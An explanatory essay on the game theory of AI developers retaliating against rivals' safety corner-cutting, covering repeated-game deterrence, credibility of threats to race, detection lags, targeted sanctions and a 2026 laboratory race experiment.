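# Punishing an AI developer that cuts corners on safety when retaliation means racing faster

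## Why retaliation by racing is a problem

Companies that build advanced AI systems compete to release them early, but testing a model for dangerous abilities and repairing the faults found delays its release. Corner-cutting means skipping or shortening this safety work to develop or release a system sooner. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that competition can push companies to cut corners even where regulators, liability law and customers all reward safe products. A company that would do a good deal of safety work if it were certain to be first may do less in a race.

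At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). If no government enforces such an agreement, developers have to rely on their own power to punish one another.

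Retaliating against a rival's corner-cutting by racing and cutting corners oneself raises the risk for everyone. Yet it is the obvious punishment, and it needs neither a new institution nor anyone's permission. Safe developers may even drop their precautions without deciding to punish anyone, simply to avoid falling further behind. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes this reaction in a model of the AI race. The alternative is a targeted penalty, which falls mainly on the offender and does not itself lower anyone's safety. Public criticism and the withdrawal of a partnership are two candidates.

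### Two developers and one table

Suppose there are two developers, A and B. In every round, which might be one generation of models, each chooses to be careful or fast without knowing the other's choice. The points stand for whatever the developers value, such as profit or influence.

| | B careful | B fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A careful | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| A fast | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

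If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 5 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. A does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both get 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing. *Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) traces its study to a 1950 experiment by two Rand Corporation researchers. Pommey's *Game Theory* also uses these textbook numbers.

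The order of the four payoffs matters more than their size, and it is open to dispute. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe players get 2 each in a round and two safe players get only 1 each. Racing can still leave both players worse off over the whole game, because danger accumulates. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual racing is therefore the worse outcome only when the risk of disaster exceeds 9/68, or about 13%. Below that, a threat to race would not work as a punishment, because both sides would prefer the race.

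If the game in the table is played only once, both developers go fast. In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round, and each can base its next choice on what the other has done. How much this helps depends on d, the weight a developer places on the next round, which is a number between 0 and 1. If d is 0.8, a point in the next round is worth 0.8 of a point now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.64.

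The weight d can stand for impatience or for the chance of another round, an equivalence that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the mathematician John Nash. For AI developers, the second reading may matter more. A company that expects the current round to settle the race for good has a d close to zero. Similarly, in a model by Han and colleagues, when developers could win the final prize soon, those who ignored safety prevailed unless disaster was very likely.

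The simplest way to use repetition is grim trigger, a strategy of restraint until the first breach and racing for ever after it. Suppose that both developers follow it and A considers a breach. If A stays careful, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

If A breaches, it gets 5 once. From then on B races, A's best answer is to race too, and A gets 1 a round:

5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d).

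Staying careful is at least as good when 3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, and so

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

When the discount factor d is 0.8, developer A gets 15 points from restraint and 9 from cutting corners. When d is 0.4, A gets 5 points from restraint and about 5.7 from cutting corners, so it cuts corners despite the threat of retaliation.

### Wasteful threats and empty threats

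The calculation assumes that A believes B's threat to race. A threat is credible if the punisher would still want to carry it out after the breach. B's threat can be credible even if racing would hurt B.

In the table as it stands, if A has cut corners and B expects A to go on racing, B gets 0 a round by staying careful and 1 by racing. Racing is B's better reply, so the threat is credible. James Friedman proved a general version of this in 1971, which Manea (2016) sets out in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*. In an equilibrium of the single round, no player gains by changing their choice alone. Players who care enough about the future can sustain any feasible outcome that they all prefer to such an equilibrium by threatening to fall back on that equilibrium permanently.

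Punishing A by racing also hurts B, which did nothing wrong. With d at 0.8, a careful future is worth 15 points to B and a future of racing is worth 5, and B loses as much as A does from the moment the punishment starts. B avoids this loss while the threat works, because it never has to carry it out. But B may misread what A is doing, or A may be desperate enough to discount the future heavily, and a single breach, real or perceived, then leaves both companies in a permanent race.

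Now suppose that the developers share the danger of an accident, and that racing at the same time increases it so much that "both fast" is worth −1 to each. The other three cells stay the same. If A races, B gets −1 by racing and 0 by staying careful. A knows that B would rather stay careful, so B's threat to race forever is no longer credible. These payoffs make the game Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, uses the prisoner's dilemma for capability races and Chicken for brinkmanship.

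However, A would now need less patience to be deterred, if it believed that B would race for ever after a breach. A's best response to that racing would now be to return to careful work and earn 0 a round, so the breach would be worth 5 in total. Restraint is at least as good when 3/(1 − d) ≥ 5, so the threshold for d falls from 1/2 to 2/5.

Which version of the table is closer to a real race depends largely on whether a second racer adds to the danger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, at first assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, with the same probability whether one side builds or both do. A high enough risk then removes the temptation to race against a careful rival. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the turning point is a 10% risk. Racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, because holding back alone loses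 the contest without reducing the risk. The threat to race therefore stays credible, though there is less need for it.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, similarly finds that when the risk is high, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. In its model, the danger depends only on the more advanced firm. But the essay's author notes in a comment that if the loser's system can also cause a disaster, restraint can be the best choice at high enough risk, whatever the rival does. Nobody would then want to retaliate by racing.

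A threat that hurts the punisher can still be credible. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986 that players can often sustain such punishments, and Manea explains that the punishers need incentives of their own to carry them out. In the table with −1, one such plan has both developers race for exactly one round after any breach and then go back to being careful. If either fails to race in that round, the punishment round starts again. B can therefore race and get −1 now and 3 in every later round, or stay careful and get 0 now but still face the −1 in the next round. B prefers to race if d is at least 1/4, and the plan deters a breach if d is at least 1/2. The plan works as game theory, but it is hard to recommend to an industry that fears a catastrophe, because it calls for a deliberate round of maximum danger, and one round may be enough to cause an accident.

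### The public

Every number so far is a payoff to A or B. The public also bears accident risk, but the table leaves out its losses and it has no move in the game. Formal work often omits the public in this way. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which the threat to race can sustain restraint, but a disaster matters to the firms only because it ends their profits.

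Suppose, for illustration, that each fast developer has an independent 1% chance per round of causing a serious accident. If A alone cuts corners for twenty rounds, the public faces a risk of about 18%. If B retaliates and both race for twenty rounds, the risk is about 33%. The 1s in the table do not change, because they count only the companies' gains and losses, so B's threat remains credible however much it would harm outsiders. The public benefits if the threat deters A, since nobody races then, but it faces the higher risk if the threat fails and B carries it out.

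### Forgiveness and free riding

So far, credibility has concerned one developer acting alone, but two developers can also talk. After a breach, both gain by forgiving, so they may never carry out a punishment that hurts both. This is the renegotiation problem, and *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) raises it about this kind of threat. In the original table, B cannot gain by going back to careful work while A races, but if both go back together, each gets 3 a round instead of 1. A can propose that they overlook the breach just this once, and if A foresees that B will agree, the threat of an endless race does little to deter A. Cooperation can still survive if the offender has to stay careful for a time while the punisher goes fast, because the punisher then has no reason to forgive early. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) attributes this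 result to Eric van Damme.

A targeted penalty avoids much of the waste, but with more than two developers it can lead to second-order free riding, where each developer leaves the punishing to others and still shares in the benefit. Suppose A cuts corners, and a public accusation by either B or C would bring A back into line. The accuser loses 1 point, and B and C each gain 3 points from the accusation. B nets 2 points by accusing A and 3 by waiting for C to do it. C has the same incentive to wait, so A may go unpunished.

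*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) describes the trade-off in a study of how human cooperation evolved. Withdrawing from cooperation stops a free rider from exploiting the group, but the cooperators lose all the benefits of cooperating. Punishing the free rider preserves those benefits, but people who cooperate and never punish do better than those who do both. The paper's simulations give some grounds for hope, because punishment could spread when it made offenders cooperate afterwards and when punishers acted only some of the time. But the simulated agents belonged to many overlapping groups, and there are only a few leading AI developers, so this result may not apply to them.

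### Four tests for a punishment

These difficulties yield four questions to ask of any punishment, whether it consists of racing or of something milder.

1. Will the punisher carry it out? What counts is the punisher's position after the breach, when the threat has already failed. By then it may prefer to settle with the offender, or to let somebody else act.

2. Does it cost the offender more than the breach gained? In the table a one-round breach against a careful rival gains 2 points. If d is 0.8 and the penalty arrives one round later, it has to take away at least 2/0.8 = 2.5 points. Krasnow and colleagues built the same kind of condition into their simulations, since otherwise free riding would have remained the offender's best choice.

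3. Who else gets hurt? Racing harms the punisher, any developer that stayed out of the quarrel, and the public. A targeted penalty should do better, but it can still spill over onto the offender's customers or onto safety work that the two companies shared.

4. Can it start soon after the breach and stop after repair? The detection lag is the time between a breach and the moment rivals learn of it. If A cuts corners unnoticed for three rounds, with d still at 0.8, the one-off penalty that would have deterred it rises from 2.5 points to about 9.5. An end to the punishment matters too, because it gives the offender a reason to mend its ways. Under grim trigger in the original table, a developer that resumes its safety work gets 0 a round while its rival goes on racing, and 1 if it races too, so it has no reason to resume.

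## A 2026 model in which the threat to race sustains restraint

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, dated September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit will pace the frontier without a government to make them. Pacing, which Dario Amodei called for that same month, means advancing AI capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up with. The model accounts for how far a race has outrun safety work and for breaches that stay hidden for a while, neither of which fits in a four-cell table.

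At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, so a firm at full speed always advances faster than safety does. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the level of safety. Above that level, disaster happens at a rate per unit of time, called the hazard, that stays constant or rises as the leader gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

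Neither firm can change g, so corner-cutting here means developing faster than safety work allows. A firm that pauses above the line remains in danger until safety catches up. The model also assumes that only the leader's capability affects the hazard, so a second firm racing behind it adds nothing. Much of what follows depends on this assumption.

A firm's profit at any moment is

e^(a × own capability − b × rival's capability).

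The number a is the proportional gain in profit from a firm's own progress, and b is the proportional loss from its rival's progress. Since a is larger than b, both firms earn more when they advance together. The discount rate r measures how quickly later profits lose value, and it must exceed a − b, or the value of an endless race could be infinite.

Let a = 2, b = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which are numbers that Fudenberg and Koh use in one of their own illustrations. Both firms start level on the safety line, with a current profit of 1 per unit of time. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate g(a − b) = 0.5 and there is no risk, so the future is worth

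1/(r − g(a − b)) = 1/2.5 = 0.40

to each. If both race forever, profits grow faster, at a − b = 1, but a disaster may end them. With a constant hazard h, racing is worth

1/(r − (a − b) + h) = 1/(2 + h).

When the hazard rises during the race, Fudenberg and Koh replace h with the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give an endless race from the safety line the same value as the race with the rising hazard.

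### Three levels of danger

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b), which is 0.5 in the example.

If the hazard is only 0.3, racing is worth 1/2.3 = 0.435, more than the 0.40 from pacing. A threat to race is then useless because both firms prefer the race. A more complex plan of speeding up and slowing down cannot sustain permanent pacing either, since a firm that starts level and races secures at least 0.435 whatever its rival does.

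At a hazard of 0.8, racing is worth 1/2.8 = 0.357, so a breach that sets off a permanent race leaves each firm about 11% worse off than pacing. The loss is modest, but the offender gains no lead to offset it because its rival sees the breach at once and races too. In the earlier payoff table, the offender collected 5 points before the punishment began, so whether the breach was worthwhile depended on its patience. Here, with instant detection and a constant hazard, the cutoff doesn't depend on the discount rate.

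The threat to race is also credible when h = 0.8. Once the race is on, a firm that is level or behind has no reason to hold back, because it would lose profit without reducing the hazard. If the leader gives up one unit of capability, it brings the frontier one unit closer to the safety line but lowers the logarithm of its profit by a = 2. A racing leader moves away from that line at speed 1 − g, so the sacrifice reduces the hazard that builds up over the race by at most h/(1 − g) = 1.6. This is less than the loss of 2, so the leader keeps racing. The same holds as long as h is no more than (1 − g)a, which is 1 in the example.

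At a hazard of 1.2, the saving can reach 2.4. A firm with a lead on the safety line would then gain by pacing for a while even if its rival raced on, so perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium at every position the firms might reach. But at this hazard the threat to race is not needed to sustain pacing, because racing against a rival that paced forever and never retaliated would be worth 1/(r − a + gb + h) = 1/2.7 = 0.370, less than the 0.40 from pacing.

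Fudenberg and Koh combine these cutoffs in their first theorem. It covers strategies that depend only on where the two firms and the safety line currently stand:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from a level start on the safety line is not.
- From (1 − g)(a − b) up to (1 − g)a, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

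The middle band is (1 − g)b wide. If a rival's progress hardly hurts a firm's profits, b is close to zero, so there is almost no level of danger at which the threat to race is both useful and credible.

Grim trigger depends on past behaviour, so it falls outside that theorem and is covered by Proposition 3. The proposition also allows more general profit functions, and it requires the hazard never to exceed (1 − g)a. Permanent pacing is then sustainable exactly when it gives each firm at least as high a payoff as racing at every point along the path. Grim trigger is enough to sustain it, and no harsher schedule of speeds is available as punishment, because mutual racing already gives each firm its lowest equilibrium payoff.

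In this model, the threat of racing forever stops being credible at the same level of hazard where the firms no longer need it. In the game of Chicken, it stopped being credible while the offender was still tempted to cut corners. The difference comes from the assumption that only the leader creates danger.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g were 0.7, they would be 0.3 and 0.6, and a hazard of 0.8 would be high enough for pacing without any threat. Real firms that race may move staff away from safety research. That would slow the research and raise the cutoffs, making it harder to return to pacing after retaliation.

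More danger makes restraint easier in this model, but only because restraint restores safety. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh also sketch a variant in which a background risk of collapse remains after every firm has stopped. In that variant, a uniformly higher hazard prolongs the race, because firms that already face a severe risk have less of a future to protect.

### Catching up instead of racing forever

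Like grim trigger, the pacing equilibrium of the first theorem works in the middle band. A firm that has fallen behind races only until it is level again. The leader slows down to let it catch up, unless the frontier is so far above the safety line that the leader would lose too much by waiting. Both firms then return to the line. The offender loses its lead and the race ends. The follower's racing adds no danger while the other firm is still ahead. Pacing does much better than grim trigger on one of the four tests in the previous section, stopping after repair.

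Whether the leader slows down depends on what it expects to happen once the two firms are level. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader has a capability of 0.2, exactly on the safety line, and the follower has 0.1. If the leader expects both firms to pace once they are level, it slows down and neither ever crosses the line. If it expects the follower to go on racing, it races too, because racing at once is worth 0.3448 and slowing down until they are level is worth 0.3396. Both outcomes are equilibria at the same level of danger, so two firms that would each prefer to pace can still end up in a race because neither expects the other to stop.

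Once both firms are racing, they also soon lose the incentive to stop. Two firms that are level but above the line have to pause until safety catches up, and the hazard continues during the pause. With a hazard of 0.8, the formulas imply that pausing is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 0.10 units of time. After racing together for 0.10 units, the firms already need a pause that long. If they race any longer, both would rather keep racing, even if they could make a binding agreement to stop.

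Right after a breach, both firms would gain by forgiving it and returning to pacing, since pacing is worth 0.40 and racing 0.357. If renegotiation takes longer than a tenth of a time unit, the firms no longer share an interest in returning to pacing, although the public still has an interest in it. The model does not include renegotiation, and Fudenberg and Koh do not test whether grim trigger would survive it.

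### Breaches that stay hidden

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. But AI companies build models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals learn of the capability when the firm deploys it, which makes L the detection lag. The capability's profits and dangers also begin at deployment.

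A firm that breaks the agreed pace can now race unseen for L units of time and build a lead of (1 − g)L. When its rival finds out, it races too, but it can never close the gap, because both firms are now moving at full speed. With a hazard of 0.8, the breach is worth

(1 − x)/2.3 + x/2.8, where x = e^(−2.3L).

The number 2.3 is r − a + gb + h, which applies while the offender races and its rival still paces. The number 2.8 is r − a + b + h, which applies once both race. If the rival detects the breach at once, x is 1 and the breach is worth 0.357, as before. If it never does, x is 0 and the breach is worth 0.435. Pacing is worth 0.40, so the firm is indifferent when x = 0.448, and hence when

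L = −ln(0.448)/2.3 ≈ 0.35.

With a longer lag, the same credible threat no longer deters. At a lag of 0.35, the offender leads by about 0.17 by the time its rival responds, and it earns 19% more over the rest of the race than it would have if the two were level.

The table repeats the calculation for other hazards.

| Hazard | Value of racing together | Compared with pacing (0.40) | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
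| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 9% more | none |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 4% less | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 11% less | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 14% less | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 22% less | any |

Proposition 4 gives the general pattern. Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. In the middle band, pacing survives lags up to some maximum length, provided the hazard always stays below (1 − g)a. If the effective hazard is at or above (1 − g)a, pacing survives any lag, because neither firm wants to race against a rival that paces.

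These lags can't be converted directly into months. If one unit of time were a year, 0.35 would be about four months, but a discount rate of 3 would mean that a firm values profit a year away at only 5% of profit today. At a more ordinary discount rate of 20% a year, one unit would be 15 years and the tolerable lag about five years, but the firm's profits would then grow far more slowly than AI revenues have recently grown. The direction of the effects still carries over. A longer lag weakens the threat, and patience now helps, although it made no difference when detection was instant. With a discount rate r of 2 instead of 3, the firms could tolerate a lag of 0.56.

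Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to the company. Their assumption that danger begins only at deployment is weak. A company can use a capable model internally long before releasing it, and if that use is dangerous, the public bears the risk throughout that period, while rivals still know nothing about it.

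*Racing to Ruin* warns that transparency can also cause problems. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, so it cannot retaliate, and its rival learns that it has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is too long, a firm that stops first waits so long for its rival to follow that racing forever can be an equilibrium. Faster news solves this problem but can create another when each firm suspects that its rival may be of a type that never stops. With fast news, a firm loses little by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped.

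In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. When the average delay is above roughly 2.3 units of time, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms both stop immediately. When it is between about 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. Below 0.56, restraint becomes possible again. An outside evaluator who reports breaches quickly strengthens the threat to race, but one who reports restraint quickly may tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

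The July paper ends with a discussion of what would change if firms could restart development after stopping. The threat to restart could then help sustain an earlier stop, which is the idea behind the September model. But it could also sustain races that continue past the point where firms would otherwise have stopped.

### Losses that the firms do not count

At a hazard of 0.8, a permanent race costs each firm 11% but is far worse for everyone else. The chance of a disaster within one unit of time is 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55%, and it approaches certainty if the race continues. This risk has little effect on the firms because, at a discount rate of 3, most of their business's value comes from profits they expect to earn before the disaster.

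The same gap appears if firms can misread each other, which never happens in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If false alarms arrive at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time and each one sets off grim trigger, the value of pacing falls only from 0.400 to 0.398, so the firms would still adopt the arrangement. But a false alarm eventually comes, and the race that follows ends in disaster.

The threat to race can even sustain a dangerous arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh show that for a constant hazard in the middle band, if r + h is less than a, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would from pacing, and the threat of a permanent race keeps each firm to its turn. The condition does not hold in the example here, where r + h is 3.8 and a is 2. Still, the result shows that an effective threat does not guarantee safety, because firms can use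 it to enforce any arrangement that suits them both.

Fudenberg and Koh remark in a footnote that pacing would be easier to support if a firm cared about the public. Let K be the part of the public loss from a disaster that the firm counts, in the same units as its profits. In the example, with a hazard of 0.3, an endless race adds an expected discounted loss of 0.3K/3.3, or about 0.09K. Racing loses its advantage over pacing once K exceeds 0.38, which is slightly less than the 0.40 that the firm's own business is worth.

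The paper does not address whether such a firm would also be a weaker punisher, so the answer here is an inference from its formulas. Suppose a rival has breached and will race forever. If only the leader's capability creates danger, the public faces the same risk whether or not the conscientious firm races behind the rival. K then does not affect the firm's choice, and it retaliates as readily as any other firm.

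The answer changes if a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose the hazard is 0.8 with one firm racing and 1.0 with two. Racing is then worth 1/3 = 0.333 in profits to the punisher and staying at the safe pace is worth 1/3.8 = 0.263, so retaliating gains it 0.070. But retaliating also raises the expected public loss by about 0.039K, so the punisher prefers not to retaliate once K exceeds about 1.8, or roughly four and a half times the value of its own business under pacing. The public loss from an AI catastrophe could easily be larger than that.

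A conscientious firm also gains more from forgiving a breach, because returning to pacing removes the risk to the public as well as the loss of profit. So although concern for the public makes a firm less likely to cut corners, it can also make the firm's threat to race less believable. This matters most when its rival counts only profits, because that rival needs more deterrence.

Firms in this model choose only their speed, so it does not include targeted penalties, but its formulas can be used to calculate how large one would have to be. At a hazard of 0.8, a lone racer whose rival never responds gets 0.435, which is 0.035 more than it gets from pacing. A penalty that was certain to be imposed, with a present value equal to 9% of the value of pacing, would deter the breach without a second firm racing. At a hazard of 0.3, the lone racer gets 1/1.8 = 0.556, and the penalty would have to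 be about 39%. A targeted penalty could therefore work in the region where the threat to race is useless, but it would have to be severe.

### More firms, and promises instead of threats

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms agree on how dangerous the race is. Proposition 3 requires each firm to value pacing at least as much as racing, so the arrangement can fail if they disagree about the danger. If one firm believes the hazard is 0.3 and the other believes it is 0.8, the more optimistic firm expects 0.435 from a race. Even a credible threat from its rival may not deter it. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is this optimistic.

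Two other models from 2026 cover more than two firms, but neither lets a firm respond to a rival's breach by later changing its speed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains, in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a firm would suffer a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

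The threat of a race doesn't deter a firm in that position, because it is already in one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead consider commitments to go slower, and find that these can improve welfare in some environments. When a firm makes a believable promise to spend more on safety and slow its own work, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. This relies on the rivals' own fear of disaster and requires no punishment.

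Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about what one firm can achieve. In the model, three labs each choose a fixed share of computing power for capability research. When they race, they move from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months. Under a common rule, this would take 69 months. The probability of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 4.1% under the rule. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, and several are assumptions Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

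When one lab in Gan's model adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the risk falls by much less than it would under a rule that applied to every lab. The rivals' response depends on how the commercial prize is divided, and they may not slow down at all. Gan also finds that each lab races harder as the number of labs grows, if the total hazard at a given level of research stays the same.

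A firm that commits to going slowly whatever happens gives up the ability to retaliate by racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, this is harmless at a hazard of 1.2, where a rival gets 0.370 by racing against the cautious firm and 0.40 by pacing. At a hazard of 0.8, the rival gets 0.435 by racing, so the unconditional promise gives it a reason to race. The firm could instead promise to go slowly only as long as others do, but that brings back the threat to race.

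## Punishment in simulated and laboratory AI races

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms work out every consequence of a breach before they act. Evolutionary models of the AI race assume less foresight, with teams seeing how others are doing and tending to copy whoever does better. Han and colleagues built such a model in 2019 and later added sanctions and voluntary promises.

### Strategies that spread by imitation

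Two teams race through W development steps toward a prize B. A safe team completes one step a round and pays for its safety work. An unsafe team avoids this cost and completes s steps a round, but with probability p it loses everything it has earned. The teams also share a smaller profit each round, in proportion to their speeds.

The simulated population has 100 teams. When one team compares itself with another, it copies the other's strategy with probability

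1/(1 + e^(−β × the other team's payoff advantage)),

where β measures how strongly payoffs drive imitation. With β at 0.1, a team copies another that earns 10 points more about 73% of the time. Teams also switch at random now and then, so a strategy that has died out can return.

Some teams always work safely, some always work unsafely, and others follow a conditional strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. The conditional strategy retaliates in kind but is milder than grim trigger, because the retaliation stops one round after the rival returns to safe work.

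In a short race, the prize matters far more than the profits along the way. Han and colleagues use s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000 in their examples. Apart from these small profits, two safe teams average 50 points each per round. Two unsafe teams finish sooner and average 75(1 − p) each. An unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize and averages 150(1 − p), while the safe team gets nothing.

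Two safe teams therefore do better than two unsafe ones when p is above 1/3. But safety spreads more readily than corner-cutting only if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals:

50 + 0 > 150(1 − p) + 75(1 − p),

which requires p to be above 0.78. Between 1/3 and 0.78, the teams would be better off if all were safe, but imitation leads them to cut corners. This dilemma zone grows when more than two teams compete, because a single unsafe team is enough to take the prize.

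Adding the conditional strategy does not shrink the dilemma zone. A conditional team falls half a step behind in the first round and then only matches its rival's speed, so the unsafe team wins. Hidden breaches caused the same problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Retaliation does better in a long race, where the profits in each round outweigh the distant prize. With the parameters that Han and colleagues use, two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. When a safe team faces an unsafe one, the safe team earns 0.6 and the unsafe team 2.4. A conditional team that meets an unsafe one soon retaliates, which raises its own earnings from 0.6 to 2 a round and cuts its rival's from 2.4 to 2. Without outside monitoring, the formulas imply that unconditional safety spreads more readily than corner-cutting only when p is above 0.64, while the threshold for the conditional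 strategy is 0.25.

The second threshold makes retaliation look better than it is, because the formulas apply the risk of disaster only to the winner. A conditional team cuts corners just behind its rival, so it runs no risk by doing so. If it ran the same risk as the rival, its threshold would be 0.5. Outside monitoring also weakens the case for retaliation, because unconditional safety does better than copying a rival when unsafe teams are likely to get caught and lose that round's profit.

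### Paying to slow an unsafe rival

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added a team that always works safely and punishes an unsafe rival in the next round with a targeted sanction. The sanction slows the rival by s_β and the punisher by s_α. Reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refusing to collaborate, could have this effect.

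The table applies the model's formulas to a short race with s = 1.5. The last column gives the risk above which the safe strategy, with or without sanctions, spreads more readily than corner-cutting.

| Punisher's loss of speed (s_α) | Rival's loss of speed (s_β) | Result when they meet | Required risk p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | The unsafe team wins quickly | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | The punisher stops and the unsafe team wins slowly | 0.60 |
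| 1.5 | 1.5 | Neither team finishes | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 1 | The punisher wins | none |

A sanction can help even if it slows the punisher as much as the offender. When both lose one unit of speed, the unsafe team still wins, but it needs about 198 rounds instead of 67, so winning is worth much less per round. A sanction that stops both teams removes the dilemma zone entirely, but the punisher also gives up the race.

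A sanction that slows the offender a lot and the punisher only a little has a different drawback, which is that it can suppress risk-taking that would have left the teams better off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. In the last row, the punisher moves at 0.7 steps a round and the offender at 0.5, so safe behaviour spreads even when the risk is very low. If p is 0.1, two unsafe teams would average 67.5 points a round and two safe teams 50.

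Their "innovation zone", where this can happen, extends up to a one-in-three chance of disaster when s is 1.5. Welfare in the model is the teams' average payoff. If a disaster also harmed the public, much of what the model counts as beneficial innovation would not be beneficial.

In the last row, the punisher also wins the race by punishing. This makes its threat credible, but a real company would then have a reason to accuse even a careful rival. Teams in the model can punish only moves that are actually unsafe, and they do so automatically. The model therefore assumes that the punisher will act after a breach, which is the first of the four tests.

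Second-order free riding still appears. Once the unsafe teams are gone, safe teams that would punish earn the same as safe teams that never would. The non-punishers can then spread by chance, which lets unsafe teams return, and the population cycles among the three strategies.

Safe teams could instead give up some speed to help other safe teams go faster. Such rewards do not cause over-regulation. In the dilemma zone, however, they reduce unsafe behaviour more than sanctions do only if the helpers give up a lot of speed and the recipients gain much more than the helpers lose.

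### Penalties for broken promises

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which teams choose whether to accept the risk of penalties. Before the race, each team can pledge to work safely, and the pledge takes effect only if both teams make it. If a team then breaks its pledge, its rival or an outside institution can impose a sanction that slows it down. A team that never pledged can cut corners without a penalty.

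Some teams pledge and then cheat, while others, called second-order free riders, keep their pledge but never punish cheats. With s at 1.5 and a sanction that slows the offender by one unit of speed, openly unsafe teams dominate when the risk is low, teams that keep their pledge and punish cheats dominate when it is moderate, and teams that are safe without pledging dominate when it is high. Pledges backed by punishment thus reduce unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone and mostly avoid over-regulation. If punishing also slows the punisher by one unit, some cheats survive. Results are similar when an institution does the punishing.

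In the main version of the model, teams willing to pledge retaliate against any rival that refuses by cutting corners, while teams that break a pledge face a targeted penalty. Han and colleagues found similar levels of safety in a version where the willing teams stay safe whatever the rival does. This favours the targeted penalty over retaliation, though only in a model where teams always notice a broken pledge.

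### People in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, put pairs of people into a race with the same speeds and round payoffs. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or each player got 50 if they were tied.

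A winner who had made unsafe moves could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. The loser always kept the points from each round. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Every 100 points were worth £2.

From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe move 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The study was designed to compare the two higher levels, which did not differ significantly. The researchers added the 10% treatment and recruited its participants later. About 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the higher rate of unsafe moves at 10% may not be due to risk alone.

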